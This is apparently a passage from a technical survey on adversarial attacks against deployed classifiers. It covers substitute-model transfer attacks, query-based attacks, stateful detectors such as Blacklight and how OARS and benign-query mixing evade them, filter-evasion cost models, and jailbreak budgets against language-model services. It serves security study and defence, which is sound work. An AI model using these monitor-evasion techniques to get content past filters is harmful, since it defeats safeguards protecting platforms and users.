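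Earlier interviews suggest that many companies would not have noticed a leak. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, spoke to 28 organisations, most in fields such as finance, health care and security. Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their models at all. Many security analysts assumed that the makers of popular machine learning toolkits had already hardened them against attack.

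Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Only two chose adversarial examples. One large retailer worried that someone might reverse-engineer its algorithm, which suggests that it valued secrecy more for protecting its property than for preventing evasion. The sample is small and predates public chatbots, but *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites separate interviews with 72 practitioners that also found low awareness of such threats because companies put functionality first.

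### How a substitute model gets round secrecy

An attacker who can send inputs to a model and see its answers can build a substitute instead of stealing the model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed how to do this using only the labels that the target returns.

1. He collects a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, sends them to the target and records the labels.
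2. He trains a copy on these pairs. To get more pairs, he shifts each input $x$ to $x + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_y(x))$, where $F_y$ is the copy's score for the label $y$ that the target gave and η is a small step. This explores the directions in which the copy's answer changes fastest. He asks the target to label the new inputs and trains the copy again. Each round doubles the number of pairs.
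3. He attacks the copy. Since he holds its weights, he can compute its gradient and prepare adversarial examples, for instance with one large step of projected gradient descent.
4. He sends these examples to the target, which often makes the same mistakes.

The team tried this on MetaMind, a company that trained models automatically for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits and got back a classifier that was 95% accurate and whose design they could not see. For the attack, they drew 100 digits on a laptop's trackpad, expanded these to 6,400 labelled images, and trained a copy of the classifier on them. The copy was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier misread 78.7% of the adversarial examples made using it. When the team started from 150 images in a standard test set instead, the classifier misread 84.2%.

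A label for one of ten digits carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so the 6,400 labels carried at most about 21,000 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes. That is almost certainly too little to reconstruct the classifier's weights. The attacker needed only a rough idea of where the classifier's answers change, and could supply the rest from knowledge of what digits look like.

Papernot and colleagues also provide evidence on how much hiding a model's design protects it. They attacked their own classifier with substitutes of nine different designs. The substitute that shared the target's design achieved a transfer rate of 75.7%, while the other eight ranged from 43.5% to 66.0% and averaged 57.7%. The team describes the choice of design as having a limited effect, but a wrong guess lowered the transfer rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Keeping the design secret therefore gives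 modest protection, though an attacker could train several substitutes and keep the best.

### Transfer rates against commercial services

The same team reported still higher rates against models hosted by Amazon (96.2%) and Google (88.9%). *Practical Black-Box Attacks* and its companion, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), made a strong case that secrecy alone does not stop an attacker, since the team did not know what learning technique either company used. The rates are weaker evidence about commercial products, because the researchers had created the target models on their own accounts. In the MetaMind test, the highest rates also came from changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual limit of 0.031.

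Services that companies had trained on their own data proved harder to fool. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, in which researchers prepared images using a group of public models, without querying the service beforehand. Only 18% of the images made Clarifai return the particular wrong label the researchers wanted.

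In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different substitutes, training methods and attacks into 180 set-ups and applied each to 200 images. On average, Google's service misclassified 23.2% of the altered photographs, Baidu's 19.3%, Amazon's 7.1% and Alibaba's 6.4%. The team warns against ranking the companies by these figures, which depend on ten kinds of object and a hand-made list of acceptable labels. The rates may also include some photographs that a service would have misclassified even if they had not been altered.

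The average over all the set-ups describes an attacker who picks his method at random. Mao and colleagues present it as a guide to what an inexperienced attacker could expect. An attacker with some skill would do better, although it isn't obvious what he should learn, because several rules from laboratory studies failed on the real services. No substitute design was best overall, and simpler substitutes were not reliably better than complex ones. Single-step attacks transferred better than those that refined the image over many steps, probably because the refined images exploited peculiarities of the substitute.

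Attack methods have improved since then. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) prepared adversarial images using three public classifiers and showed them to five commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded. The models' average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.5%. A well-known method from 2018 lowered it only to 74.7%, and the best earlier method they tried, from 2023, lowered it to 56.8%. The same kind of secrecy therefore protected these models much less in 2025 than the 2018 method would have suggested. However, the pixel changes were twice the usual limit, so the figures overstate what an attacker could do with changes that nobody would notice.

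Niu and colleagues also tested their method on ordinary image classifiers, where hiding the weights would have stopped most attempts to force a particular wrong answer but few attempts to cause any wrong answer at all. An attacker who held the weights of one standard classifier could make it give a wrong answer 99.3% of the time, and the same images worked on eight other classifiers 79.9% of the time. When the attacker needed a particular wrong answer, the success rate fell from 90.7% on the classifier whose weights he held to about 8.5% on the others.

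This is less reassuring for spam and malware filters than it sounds, because a filter that returns only "spam" or "legitimate" can misclassify a spam message only as legitimate, which is what the spammer wants.

### A defence against attackers who use public models

If attackers mostly rely on public models, a defender can prepare for attacks from those models. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) does this and calls the white-box threat model unrealistic. David Wagner co-wrote both *PubDef* and the earlier *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

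The attacker in PubDef can download every public model for the task and run known attacks on them. He cannot see the target's weights or training data, train a model of his own, or send the target a long series of queries. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that training a model may cost him more than the attack would earn, and that a company can stop the queries in other ways.

The defender chooses three or four public models that differ in how their makers trained them, prepares adversarial examples on each, and trains the new model $f_\theta$ to classify those as well as ordinary images:

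$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}), y)\right]$$

Here $x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the example made with the $i$-th combination of public model and attack method, and $\pi_i$ is the weight the defender gives that combination. Ordinary adversarial training, the main defence against white-box attacks, instead uses examples made on the model the defender is training.

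PubDef was tested against 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and its reported accuracy is for the most damaging combination of model and attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes.

| Training | ImageNet: no attack | ImageNet: attacked | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
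| Best adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 96.1% | 88.6% |

PubDef beat the best white-box defence by 27 percentage points on attacked ImageNet photographs and was nearly as accurate as an undefended model on ordinary ones. This is a good reason to state the attacker's access precisely, because a defender who prepares only for white-box attackers can be less protected against more common attackers.

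In the first row of the table, secret weights gave an ordinary model no protection, whereas Mao and colleagues found that most transfer attacks on commercial services failed. Much of the difference probably comes from how the attacker chose a method. The PubDef figures are for the best of 264 combinations, which a real attacker might not be able to identify without many trials. The public models were also trained on the same task and labels as the target, while a commercial service's labels and training data may be quite unlike those of any public model.

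Sitawarin and colleagues published PubDef's method and code, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, but they assume that the weights and training data stay secret. An attacker who can train models could follow the published recipe to make another PubDef model and prepare attacks on that. The attacker could also train a substitute on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did. PubDef's threat model excludes both approaches. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is not perfect or suitable everywhere, and they regard secret weights alone as inadequate protection.

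### How three companies lost their secrets

Companies also lose secrets through carelessness or by shipping them to customers. In three well-known cases, the people who obtained the secrets were researchers or independent developers. Criminals may obtain such secrets too without it becoming known, because unlike researchers they have good reason not to publish what they find.

Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of emails, the lines of technical information that most mail programs hide. In 2019 two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the filter. The copy showed them which words made a message look safer or more suspicious. A score gives an attacker more information than a verdict alone, so including the scores made the attack easier. The US government's database of software vulnerabilities lists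 the leak as CVE-2019-20634. If Proofpoint had left the scores out, attackers could still have built a copy from the filter's verdicts, but more slowly.

Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, exposed its source code through a badly configured server. TechCrunch reported in April 2020 that the company had protected the code with a password but let anyone register as a new user. Mossab Hussein of the security firm SpiderSilk found the code, along with credentials for the company's cloud storage, which held copies of its apps and about 70,000 videos from a camera in the lobby of a residential building. Hussein reported the problem to the company, and no known attack on the face-recognition model followed. An attacker with those credentials would have had little reason to compute a gradient, since he could have taken the company's files directly. Two months before TechCrunch's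 report, an intruder had taken Clearview's customer list.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The check relied on NeuralHash, a secret neural network stored on customers' devices. NeuralHash turns a picture into a short code, or hash, and is meant to give near-identical pictures the same hash. Less than two weeks later, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar revealed that the network was already present in released versions of Apple's operating systems, under disguised names. He had extracted it and published instructions for doing so. Within hours, the researcher Cory Cornelius had used it to make two quite different pictures with the same hash. This raised the possibility that someone could send a person harmless-looking pictures that the system would mistake for illegal ones.

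Apple replied that this was not the final version of NeuralHash. It also planned to check any matches with a second, secret hash computed only on its own servers, and then have people review them. An attacker could not have extracted the second hash from a phone and would have had few chances to observe its outputs, so it would have been much harder to discover than the first. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, before anyone could find out how well it would have worked.

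## Query limits, monitoring and layered systems

Most services cannot hide their outputs, as Apple planned to with its second hash, because they exist to answer anyone who sends an input. They can still limit how many answers each person gets, look for signs that someone is building an attack, and close that person's account. The usual white-box test leaves out these measures. Whether that makes it too pessimistic depends on how many queries a real attack needs and what the attacker loses by sending them.

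### Searching with outputs alone

To estimate the gradient from confidence scores, an attacker adds a little random noise to his image, checks how the scores change, and repeats this with different noise. NES, an attack from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, combines the answers like this:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(x+\sigma u_i,\, y)\,u_i$$

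Each $u_i$ is a random noise pattern, σ is the strength of the noise and $n$ is the number of queries. Patterns that raised the loss most get the most weight, so the sum points roughly along the gradient. The attacker takes one step of projected gradient descent with this estimate and repeats the process from the new image. The Square attack also uses scores but does not estimate a gradient. It changes the pixels inside a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the loss rises, and uses smaller squares as the attack proceeds.

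A service that returns only its final decision gives the attacker less to work with. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe the search that most decision-based attacks share:

1. The attacker picks a direction in which to alter the image and moves far enough along it for the classifier to give a wrong answer.
2. He finds the point where the answer changes by repeatedly halving the interval between the original image and the altered one. Ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its length.
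3. He adjusts the direction slightly and checks whether the answer now changes closer to the original. If it does, he keeps the new direction and measures again.

The attacker repeats the last two steps until the alteration is small enough. The first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack of 2017, needed more than 100,000 queries to succeed reliably. Later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. An attack called RayS typically needed 328 queries against a standard ImageNet classifier to bring the alteration within the usual limit of 8 brightness levels.

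All these methods send many nearly identical images, because the attacker learns from how small changes to the image affect the answer. Few ordinary users would upload the same photograph several hundred times with slightly different noise.

### Spotting an attack while someone builds it

Stateful detection looks for this pattern by comparing each query with earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, introduced the idea. Carlini and Wagner had helped set the worst-case standard, but this paper argued that defences against white-box attacks had proved elusive and that black-box defences deserved more study. In its design, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, which the service uses to measure the average distance between a new image and the 50 most similar ones from the same account. If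 that distance is too small, the service bans the account. The paper proposed combining this with a defence against transfer attacks.

If a defense keeps a separate query record for each account, an attacker can evade it by opening more accounts. Blacklight, published in 2022, therefore keeps one record for all users. It coarsely rounds each pixel's brightness, hashes many overlapping runs of pixels, and keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. Slight noise rarely changes the rounded values, so two slightly different versions of a photograph share most of their hashes. When a new fingerprint is too similar to an old one, Blacklight rejects the query but leaves the account open.

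Blacklight's designers reported that none of the attacks they tried succeeded against it. Its record of past queries cannot grow forever, so they assumed that the service would clear it about once a day. They estimated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the record to be cleared before sending each new query.

### Eykholt's experiments on CIFAR-10

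Eykholt and colleagues used Blacklight to support their argument that the worst-case standard ignores useful defences. They trained one image classifier normally and another adversarially. They attacked both with white-box projected gradient descent and the black-box Square attack, limiting each attack to changes of up to 8 brightness levels.

They then ran 100 trials for each combination of model and attack. Each trial began with a random image that the model classified correctly, and the attacker won if he got a wrong answer before Blacklight matched two of his queries. This version of Blacklight compared each query with only the previous 50 queries.

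| Training | Accuracy: no attack | Accuracy: gradient descent | Accuracy: Square | Wins against Blacklight: gradient descent | Wins against Blacklight: Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% | 41 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% | 7 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

Without Blacklight, both attacks succeeded in every trial against both models. Blacklight helped the adversarially trained model more than the ordinary one. On the ordinary model, the first step of gradient descent often produced a wrong answer, so the attack ended before Blacklight had a second query to compare. Adversarial training forced the attacker to take more steps, which made the attack easier to detect. This supports the team's complaint about how reviewers treat partial defences, because a defence that only slows an attacker down can make another defence work better.

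The gradient descent figures, however, have a serious flaw. Anyone who can compute the exact gradient has the weights, so they can run the whole attack on their own computer, where Blacklight cannot compare their queries, and then send the service one finished image. Eykholt and colleagues recognise elsewhere in their paper that a local copy allows unlimited queries and that a service is very unlikely to hand out gradients, but they assumed monitored white-box access to keep the experiment simple. The drop from 100 wins to 7 therefore does not apply to an attacker who has the weights, and only the Square results are relevant to real monitoring.

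The trials also seem to have been easier for the attacker than the accuracy figures suggest. Under a gradient descent attack, the adversarially trained model still correctly classified about 62% of the images it normally got right. Yet without a detector, the same attack succeeded in all 100 trials against that model, after an average of 21 queries. One possible explanation is that the limit of 8 brightness levels applied afresh in each round of the attack, so the changes added up to more than 8 levels.

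### Harmless queries and false alarms

An attacker who suspects monitoring can mix harmless images among his queries. Eykholt and colleagues tried this against the adversarially trained model. With 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack steps, gradient descent succeeded in 25 trials instead of 7, and Square in 23 instead of 13. The reported Square results cover only 90 of the 100 trials. With still more harmless rounds, nearly every attack succeeded, because the earlier attack queries had dropped out of Blacklight's record.

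Eykholt and colleagues reply that the extra queries take time and money, and that the attacker must guess the length of the record before starting. A guess that is too low alerts the defender. Their record was unusually easy to fill. If Blacklight kept a full day of everyone's queries, as its designers intended, 35 rounds of harmless images would achieve nothing.

A longer record shared by all users might produce more false alarms, for instance when two tourists photograph the same monument. Eykholt and colleagues tested this by running Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 recordings of voice commands, and found no false matches. This is encouraging, but these were researchers' test sets, whereas in live traffic people send the same photograph twice or upload a picture that thousands of others have already shared.

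Larger collections also offer more chances for a false match, since a million images form about 10,000 times as many pairs as 10,000 images do. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a false alarm rate of 0.2% for Blacklight on about a million small images. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million images a day would wrongly reject 20,000 of them. Some customers would be affected much more than others. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that Blacklight may reject a run of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical even when no one is attacking.

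### Learning from each rejection

Feng and colleagues found a better way past these detectors than sending harmless images. Whenever Blacklight rejects a query, the attacker learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. Their method, OARS, uses this information. The attacker first sends test queries to find out how different two images must be to avoid rejection. He then runs an ordinary attack with noise of about that strength and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. He doesn't need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it has one.

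The team added OARS to six existing attacks and tried them on 100 images each. Without OARS, none of the six ever succeeded against Blacklight. These are the results with it, where the query counts are averages over successful attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10: success | Queries | ImageNet: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
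| Square | Scores | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | Decisions | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | Decisions | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | Decisions | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | Decisions | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder. Even so, Blacklight added little to the attacker's costs. NES takes about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, and Blacklight increased that by about 70%. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra queries cost less than a dollar. In the most expensive case, HopSkipJump on ImageNet, they cost about $18.

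Feng and colleagues also tried to repair Blacklight. When they lowered the similarity at which it rejected images, its false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that a trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms is inherent in this kind of defence. They derived upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of similarity detectors can catch at a given false alarm rate.

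Another possible repair is to hide the rejections. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* that OARS might work less well if Blacklight did not reveal its rejections, although they expect attackers to find a way of detecting them. Feng and colleagues considered a version that answers suspicious queries with random labels. An attacker could still use the pattern of answers to work out which ones were random. The random labels would also cause errors, since an innocent user who sent the same image twice might get a wrong answer.

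Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that a fixed defence will always give attackers something stable to learn. They want defenders to use reinforcement learning to adjust their responses during an attack, and they expect attackers to do the same. They still consider monitoring a necessary addition to adversarial training, because a decision-based attack needs many queries, so defenders can detect it from its behaviour.

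Some later attacks do not need the rejections. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a decision-based attack that randomises its queries so that their fingerprints rarely match. Blacklight detected none of these attacks on ImageNet.

This is strong evidence against relying on Blacklight as its designers described it, but weaker evidence against monitoring in general, because Blacklight lets an attacker collect rejections without penalty. Feng and colleagues appear to have attacked only classifiers without adversarial training, so their results do not show in how many of Eykholt's 100 trials OARS would have succeeded against the adversarially trained model.

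### What a flagged query costs

A penalty changes which queries the attacker should avoid. Suppose he wants to get a pornographic image past a platform's filter. If the filter accepts one of his test images, the platform publishes it and nothing else happens. If the filter flags the image, he may lose his account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

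where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all the queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those that the filter flags, $c_0$ is the small cost of sending any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger additional cost of a flag. Earlier attacks had aimed only at reducing the total. In tests on ImageNet, the filter would have flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries.

The team reduced the number of flags by changing how the attacker measures distance. Repeated halving needs few queries, but about half of them are flagged. The attacker can instead start from a heavily altered image that the filter accepts and move towards the original in small steps until the first flag. Measuring to within a thousandth may take hundreds of queries instead of ten, but only one of them is flagged. The paper's title refers to a similar puzzle, in which someone must find the highest floor from which an egg survives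 a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

Across several attacks, this modification reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. A further test used 200 images and a commercial filter for sexual content. The original RayS attack typically needed 225 queries, of which the filter flagged 172. The modified version needed 311, of which it flagged 79. Both versions changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels, which a viewer would notice, but the content remained recognisable.

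The commercial filter had no penalty for flagged images, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimated one from Meta's published rules. Meta stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations, but allowed users to upload up to 1,000 photographs to an album. Under such rules, the original attack would have used up about 25 accounts per image and the modified one about 12. A spammer who can post the same image thousands of times might be willing to pay for 12 accounts, but someone who needs a new image every day probably would not.

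Feng and colleagues did a similar calculation for the 2019 detector, which bans accounts for sending similar images. They ran ordinary attacks and switched to a new account after each ban. On average, the Square attack needed 2 accounts, SurFree needed 3, and HopSkipJump needed the most, 21. They consider fake accounts cheap, which may be true for a service that asks only for an email address but is less likely where customers have to prove their identity.

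Eykholt and colleagues draw a different lesson from the work of Debenedetti and colleagues, namely that even a few hundred flagged queries give a defender plenty of warning. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that unflagged queries also burden the attacker, since some of the modified attacks send millions of them for every hundred flags. Debenedetti and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. For attacks that limit the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, their most cautious methods sent 350 to 1,420 times as many queries as the originals. They thought these methods were likely to be worthwhile only if a flag hurts the attacker about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

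Moving towards the original in small steps also produces long runs of nearly identical images, which Blacklight is designed to detect. OARS avoids similar images but does nothing to reduce flags. An attacker who faces both kinds of monitoring therefore has to balance the two risks, and probably needs more queries than either set of experiments suggests. Debenedetti and colleagues left similarity detectors out of their tests because they thought banning people for repeated flags was more basic and likely to be used in any security-critical system.

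Query limits hardly affect an attacker who prepares images on a substitute model, because he needs few or no queries to the target. But if he has to train the substitute on the target's answers, he needs examples that the filter rejects as well as ones it accepts, and collecting the rejected examples also raises flags.

### Accounts on language model services

Companies that sell access to language models can also take action against accounts. OpenAI has a help page explaining why users receive warnings. *Fair ASR* (2026), which cites that page, re-evaluates black-box jailbreaks by giving each the same budget of calls to the target model. Without a common budget, a method that works on the fifth try and one that works on the five-hundredth can have the same attack success rate.

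The value of a ban depends heavily on how often each try succeeds. Take the success rates per submission from Nasr and colleagues' competition, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence and 0.4% with MELON, and suppose that the provider closed an account after seven failures, as an imagined counterpart to Meta's rule. The attacker's chance of succeeding before he lost his account would be

$$1-(1-0.111)^7 \approx 56\% \quad\text{without MELON, and}\quad 1-(1-0.004)^7 \approx 2.8\% \quad\text{with it.}$$

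On average, the attacker would need about 2 accounts without MELON and about 36 with it. This assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the provider recognises every failure as an attack. Failures may be hard to recognise with indirect prompt injection, because the attacker can practise on his own account with emails he sends himself.

Comparing queries with one another works less well for text than the first tests suggested. Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight stopped TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier misjudges a film review, cutting its success rate from 100% to 0%. A preliminary version of OARS for text raised the rate back to 78% by inserting and removing spaces and words to make the queries less alike, changing 20% of the words on average. Someone writing a jailbreak has even more freedom, because the prompt doesn't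 have to stay close to any original text.

### Facebook's four layers

Facebook's spam defences show how monitoring fits into a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe what happens when someone tries to post a pornographic image with a link that he hopes people will click. Many research papers imagine a single classifier that reads the post and immediately shows him its verdict. On Facebook, the post has to get through four layers:

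- **Automation.** The first layer checks whether a person or a program is acting. It blocks attacks that send repeated queries in a short time.
- **Access.** The second checks whether the user obtained the right to post legitimately. Most malicious activity comes from fake accounts or from real ones that somebody has taken over.
- **Activity.** The third examines behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other users. Spammers have to behave differently from ordinary people to reach a large audience.
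- **Application.** Only the fourth examines the content for nudity, hate speech and other forbidden material. This is where Facebook uses the kind of deep learning model that researchers usually attack.

If the first three layers work well, most of the violations that reach the fourth come from real people acting on a small scale. A test of the content classifier alone therefore covers only the last defense a spammer has to get past.

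When Facebook blocks a spammer, he usually can't tell which layer caught him. His picture might have failed the nudity check, or he might have posted too quickly from an account that already looked suspicious. Each layer can contain several models as well as handwritten rules. A separate step then determines whether to ban him, remove the post, show him a CAPTCHA or wait for more activity, so he may get different responses to identical posts. The layers also share information. If the access layer flags an account as possibly fake, but without enough confidence to block it, the activity layer may allow that account fewer actions.

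Some systems give an attacker even less feedback. Eykholt and colleagues mention software that looks for malware on a company's network. The malware's author never sees the software's verdict and may notice only that the malware has stopped sending messages. Someone testing a web page against the commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied would have to subscribe to the product, open the page and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. Estimating a gradient from a thousand answers is hardly practical when each answer takes that long.

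### What three layers can stop

Apruzzese and colleagues do not give catch rates for Facebook's layers, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that a system has three layers and each stops 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets through is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1\%$$

If one trick gets past all three layers, the same attacks may succeed at every layer. As many as 10% of attacks could then get through, in which case the second and third layers add no protection.

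Even a rare trick of this kind can account for most of the successful attacks. Suppose that 1% of attacks use a trick that always passes all three layers, that the layers fail independently on the rest, and that each still stops 90% overall. Each layer then lets through about 9.1% of the other attacks, and the total share that succeeds is

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.091^3 \approx 1.07\%$$

That is more than ten times the figure for independent failures, even though each layer's catch rate is unchanged. The share will rise further once other attackers hear about the trick.

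Layers are more likely to fail independently if they examine different things. Facebook's first three layers examine timing, accounts and behaviour, so altering an image's pixels doesn't help an attacker get past them. But a spammer who pays real people to post from their own accounts might get past both of the first two layers, and perhaps the third. Sharing information between layers can help the defender, because an attack that barely passes one layer then faces a stricter check at the next.

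Weak layers add little even if their failures are independent. With OARS, the Square attack succeeded 93% of the time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and 99% of the time against PIHA, another detector that compares image hashes. If the detectors failed independently, the attack would succeed against both about 92% of the time. Feng and colleagues combined the two and measured a 95% success rate.

Concealing which layer stopped an attack can matter as much as the catch rates. Suppose an attacker can vary his account, timing and content separately, and each choice has a one in ten chance of passing the layer that checks it. If the platform reveals which layer stopped him, he can work on one layer at a time, with about 10 tries for each and 30 in all. If he learns only that the post failed, he has to get all three right at once, which takes 1,000 tries on average. At seven failures per account,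 he would need about 5 accounts in the first case and about 143 in the second. A single trick that works against all three layers would also remove the benefit of concealment.

Each layer also blocks some legitimate posts, and these errors add up. If three layers each independently block 1% of legitimate posts, together they block $1-0.99^3 \approx 3\%$. Concealing which layer blocked a post makes it harder for an honest user to find out what went wrong.

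## Why attackers prefer cheap methods

Monitoring, bans and extra layers of defense make an attack harder but rarely impossible. Whether the extra effort deters an attacker depends on what he hopes to gain and what else he could do with his time. A simple model of that choice explains why elaborate attacks on a classifier can be rare for years and then become common.

### A model of cost and gain

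Suppose an attacker can choose among several methods. Method $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k$ and costs him $C_k$, and success is worth $G$ to him. His expected profit is

$$U_k = p_k G - C_k$$

He attacks only if some method has a positive expected profit, and he picks the method with the highest. If two methods are equally likely to succeed, he picks the cheaper one. An attack tailored to one defence has to earn back its extra cost through a better chance of success:

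$$(p_{\text{tailored}} - p_{\text{crude}})\,G > C_{\text{tailored}} - C_{\text{crude}}$$

Take some invented figures for a spam campaign. A crude trick, such as misspelling a few words, costs $100 and gets past the filter 30% of the time. An attack designed for this particular filter costs $4,000 and works 60% of the time. What each spammer does depends on how much a successful campaign would earn him:

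| Gain from success | While the crude trick works | After the filter's maker blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Below $333 | No attack | No attack |
| $333 to $6,667 | Crude trick | No attack |
| $6,667 to $13,000 | Crude trick | Tailored attack |
| Above $13,000 | Tailored attack | Tailored attack |

Blocking the crude trick drives away the spammers who expect to gain less than $6,667. Those who expect between $6,667 and $13,000 switch to the tailored attack, and their success rate doubles from 30% to 60%. Their expected profit still falls, from $2,900 to $2,000 for a spammer with $10,000 at stake, and removing an option can never raise it. But anyone who had concluded from the filter's earlier records that the spammers who switched don't tailor their attacks would have been wrong as soon as the filter improved. Raff and colleagues use the same reasoning when they expect attackers to turn to the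 model once a company has closed its easier points of entry.

The worst-case standard is an extreme case of this model. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that the need for profit stops constraining an attacker if his gain is infinite or his costs are zero, and that the defender has to block every possible attack only in that case. Putting no limit on computing power in a test amounts to making computing free. Herley argues that real costs are never zero, because spam would overwhelm all other traffic if sending it cost nothing.

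### Attacking a crowd

Cormac Herley had earlier used this kind of reasoning to explain why the internet works as well as it does. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), he and Dinei Florêncio, both at Microsoft Research, observed that about 20% of people used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet by most estimates fewer than 5% had their accounts hijacked each year. If attackers always found each person's weakest point, we would expect many more victims.

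Florêncio and Herley explain the difference by the way criminals work. Most of them attack a crowd and don't care who in it falls victim. With slightly simplified symbols, such an attacker's expected profit from method $k$ is

$$U(k) = (1-s)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k)\,G_i - C(N,k)$$

Here $s$ is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, $p_i(k)$ is the chance that user $i$ succumbs, $G_i$ is the gain from that user, and $C(N,k)$ is the cost of reaching all $N$ users. Because the attacker adds up his gains over all users, a method can lose money even if it would work perfectly on thousands of them. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts are worth. For an attacker targeting one person, the sum has only one term, so he looks for that person's weakest point.

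In a later paper, Herley adds that finding the right victims is also expensive. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to cover his costs, he needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable people as among the rest. By comparison, a positive mammogram, the product of decades of medical research, is only about 14.5 times as common among women who have cancer as among those who don't. An attacker who gets into an account may still fail to get money out of it, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore need accomplices to move the money on before anyone notices, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice.

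Mass attacks are so cheap that attacks requiring effort for each victim have trouble competing. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010) describes an example from Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. A documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker with the same budget who spent an hour at the minimum wage on each victim could reach 386 people. To break even, he would have to earn about $7.25 per person, roughly 900,000 times what the spammer earned per email. Herley concludes that individual targeting pays only if a few people are worth far more than everyone else and the attacker can identify them.

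This is good evidence that criminals seldom research ordinary people one at a time. It is weaker evidence about attacks on classifiers, because a large email provider uses much the same filter for all its customers. An attacker who finds a way past that filter can use it on everybody, so he can tailor an attack once and reuse it in millions of messages. People's varied habits, which protect them from password guessing, offer little protection here. The threat depends on how often attackers are willing to do that initial work.

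### How slowly attackers adopt new exploits

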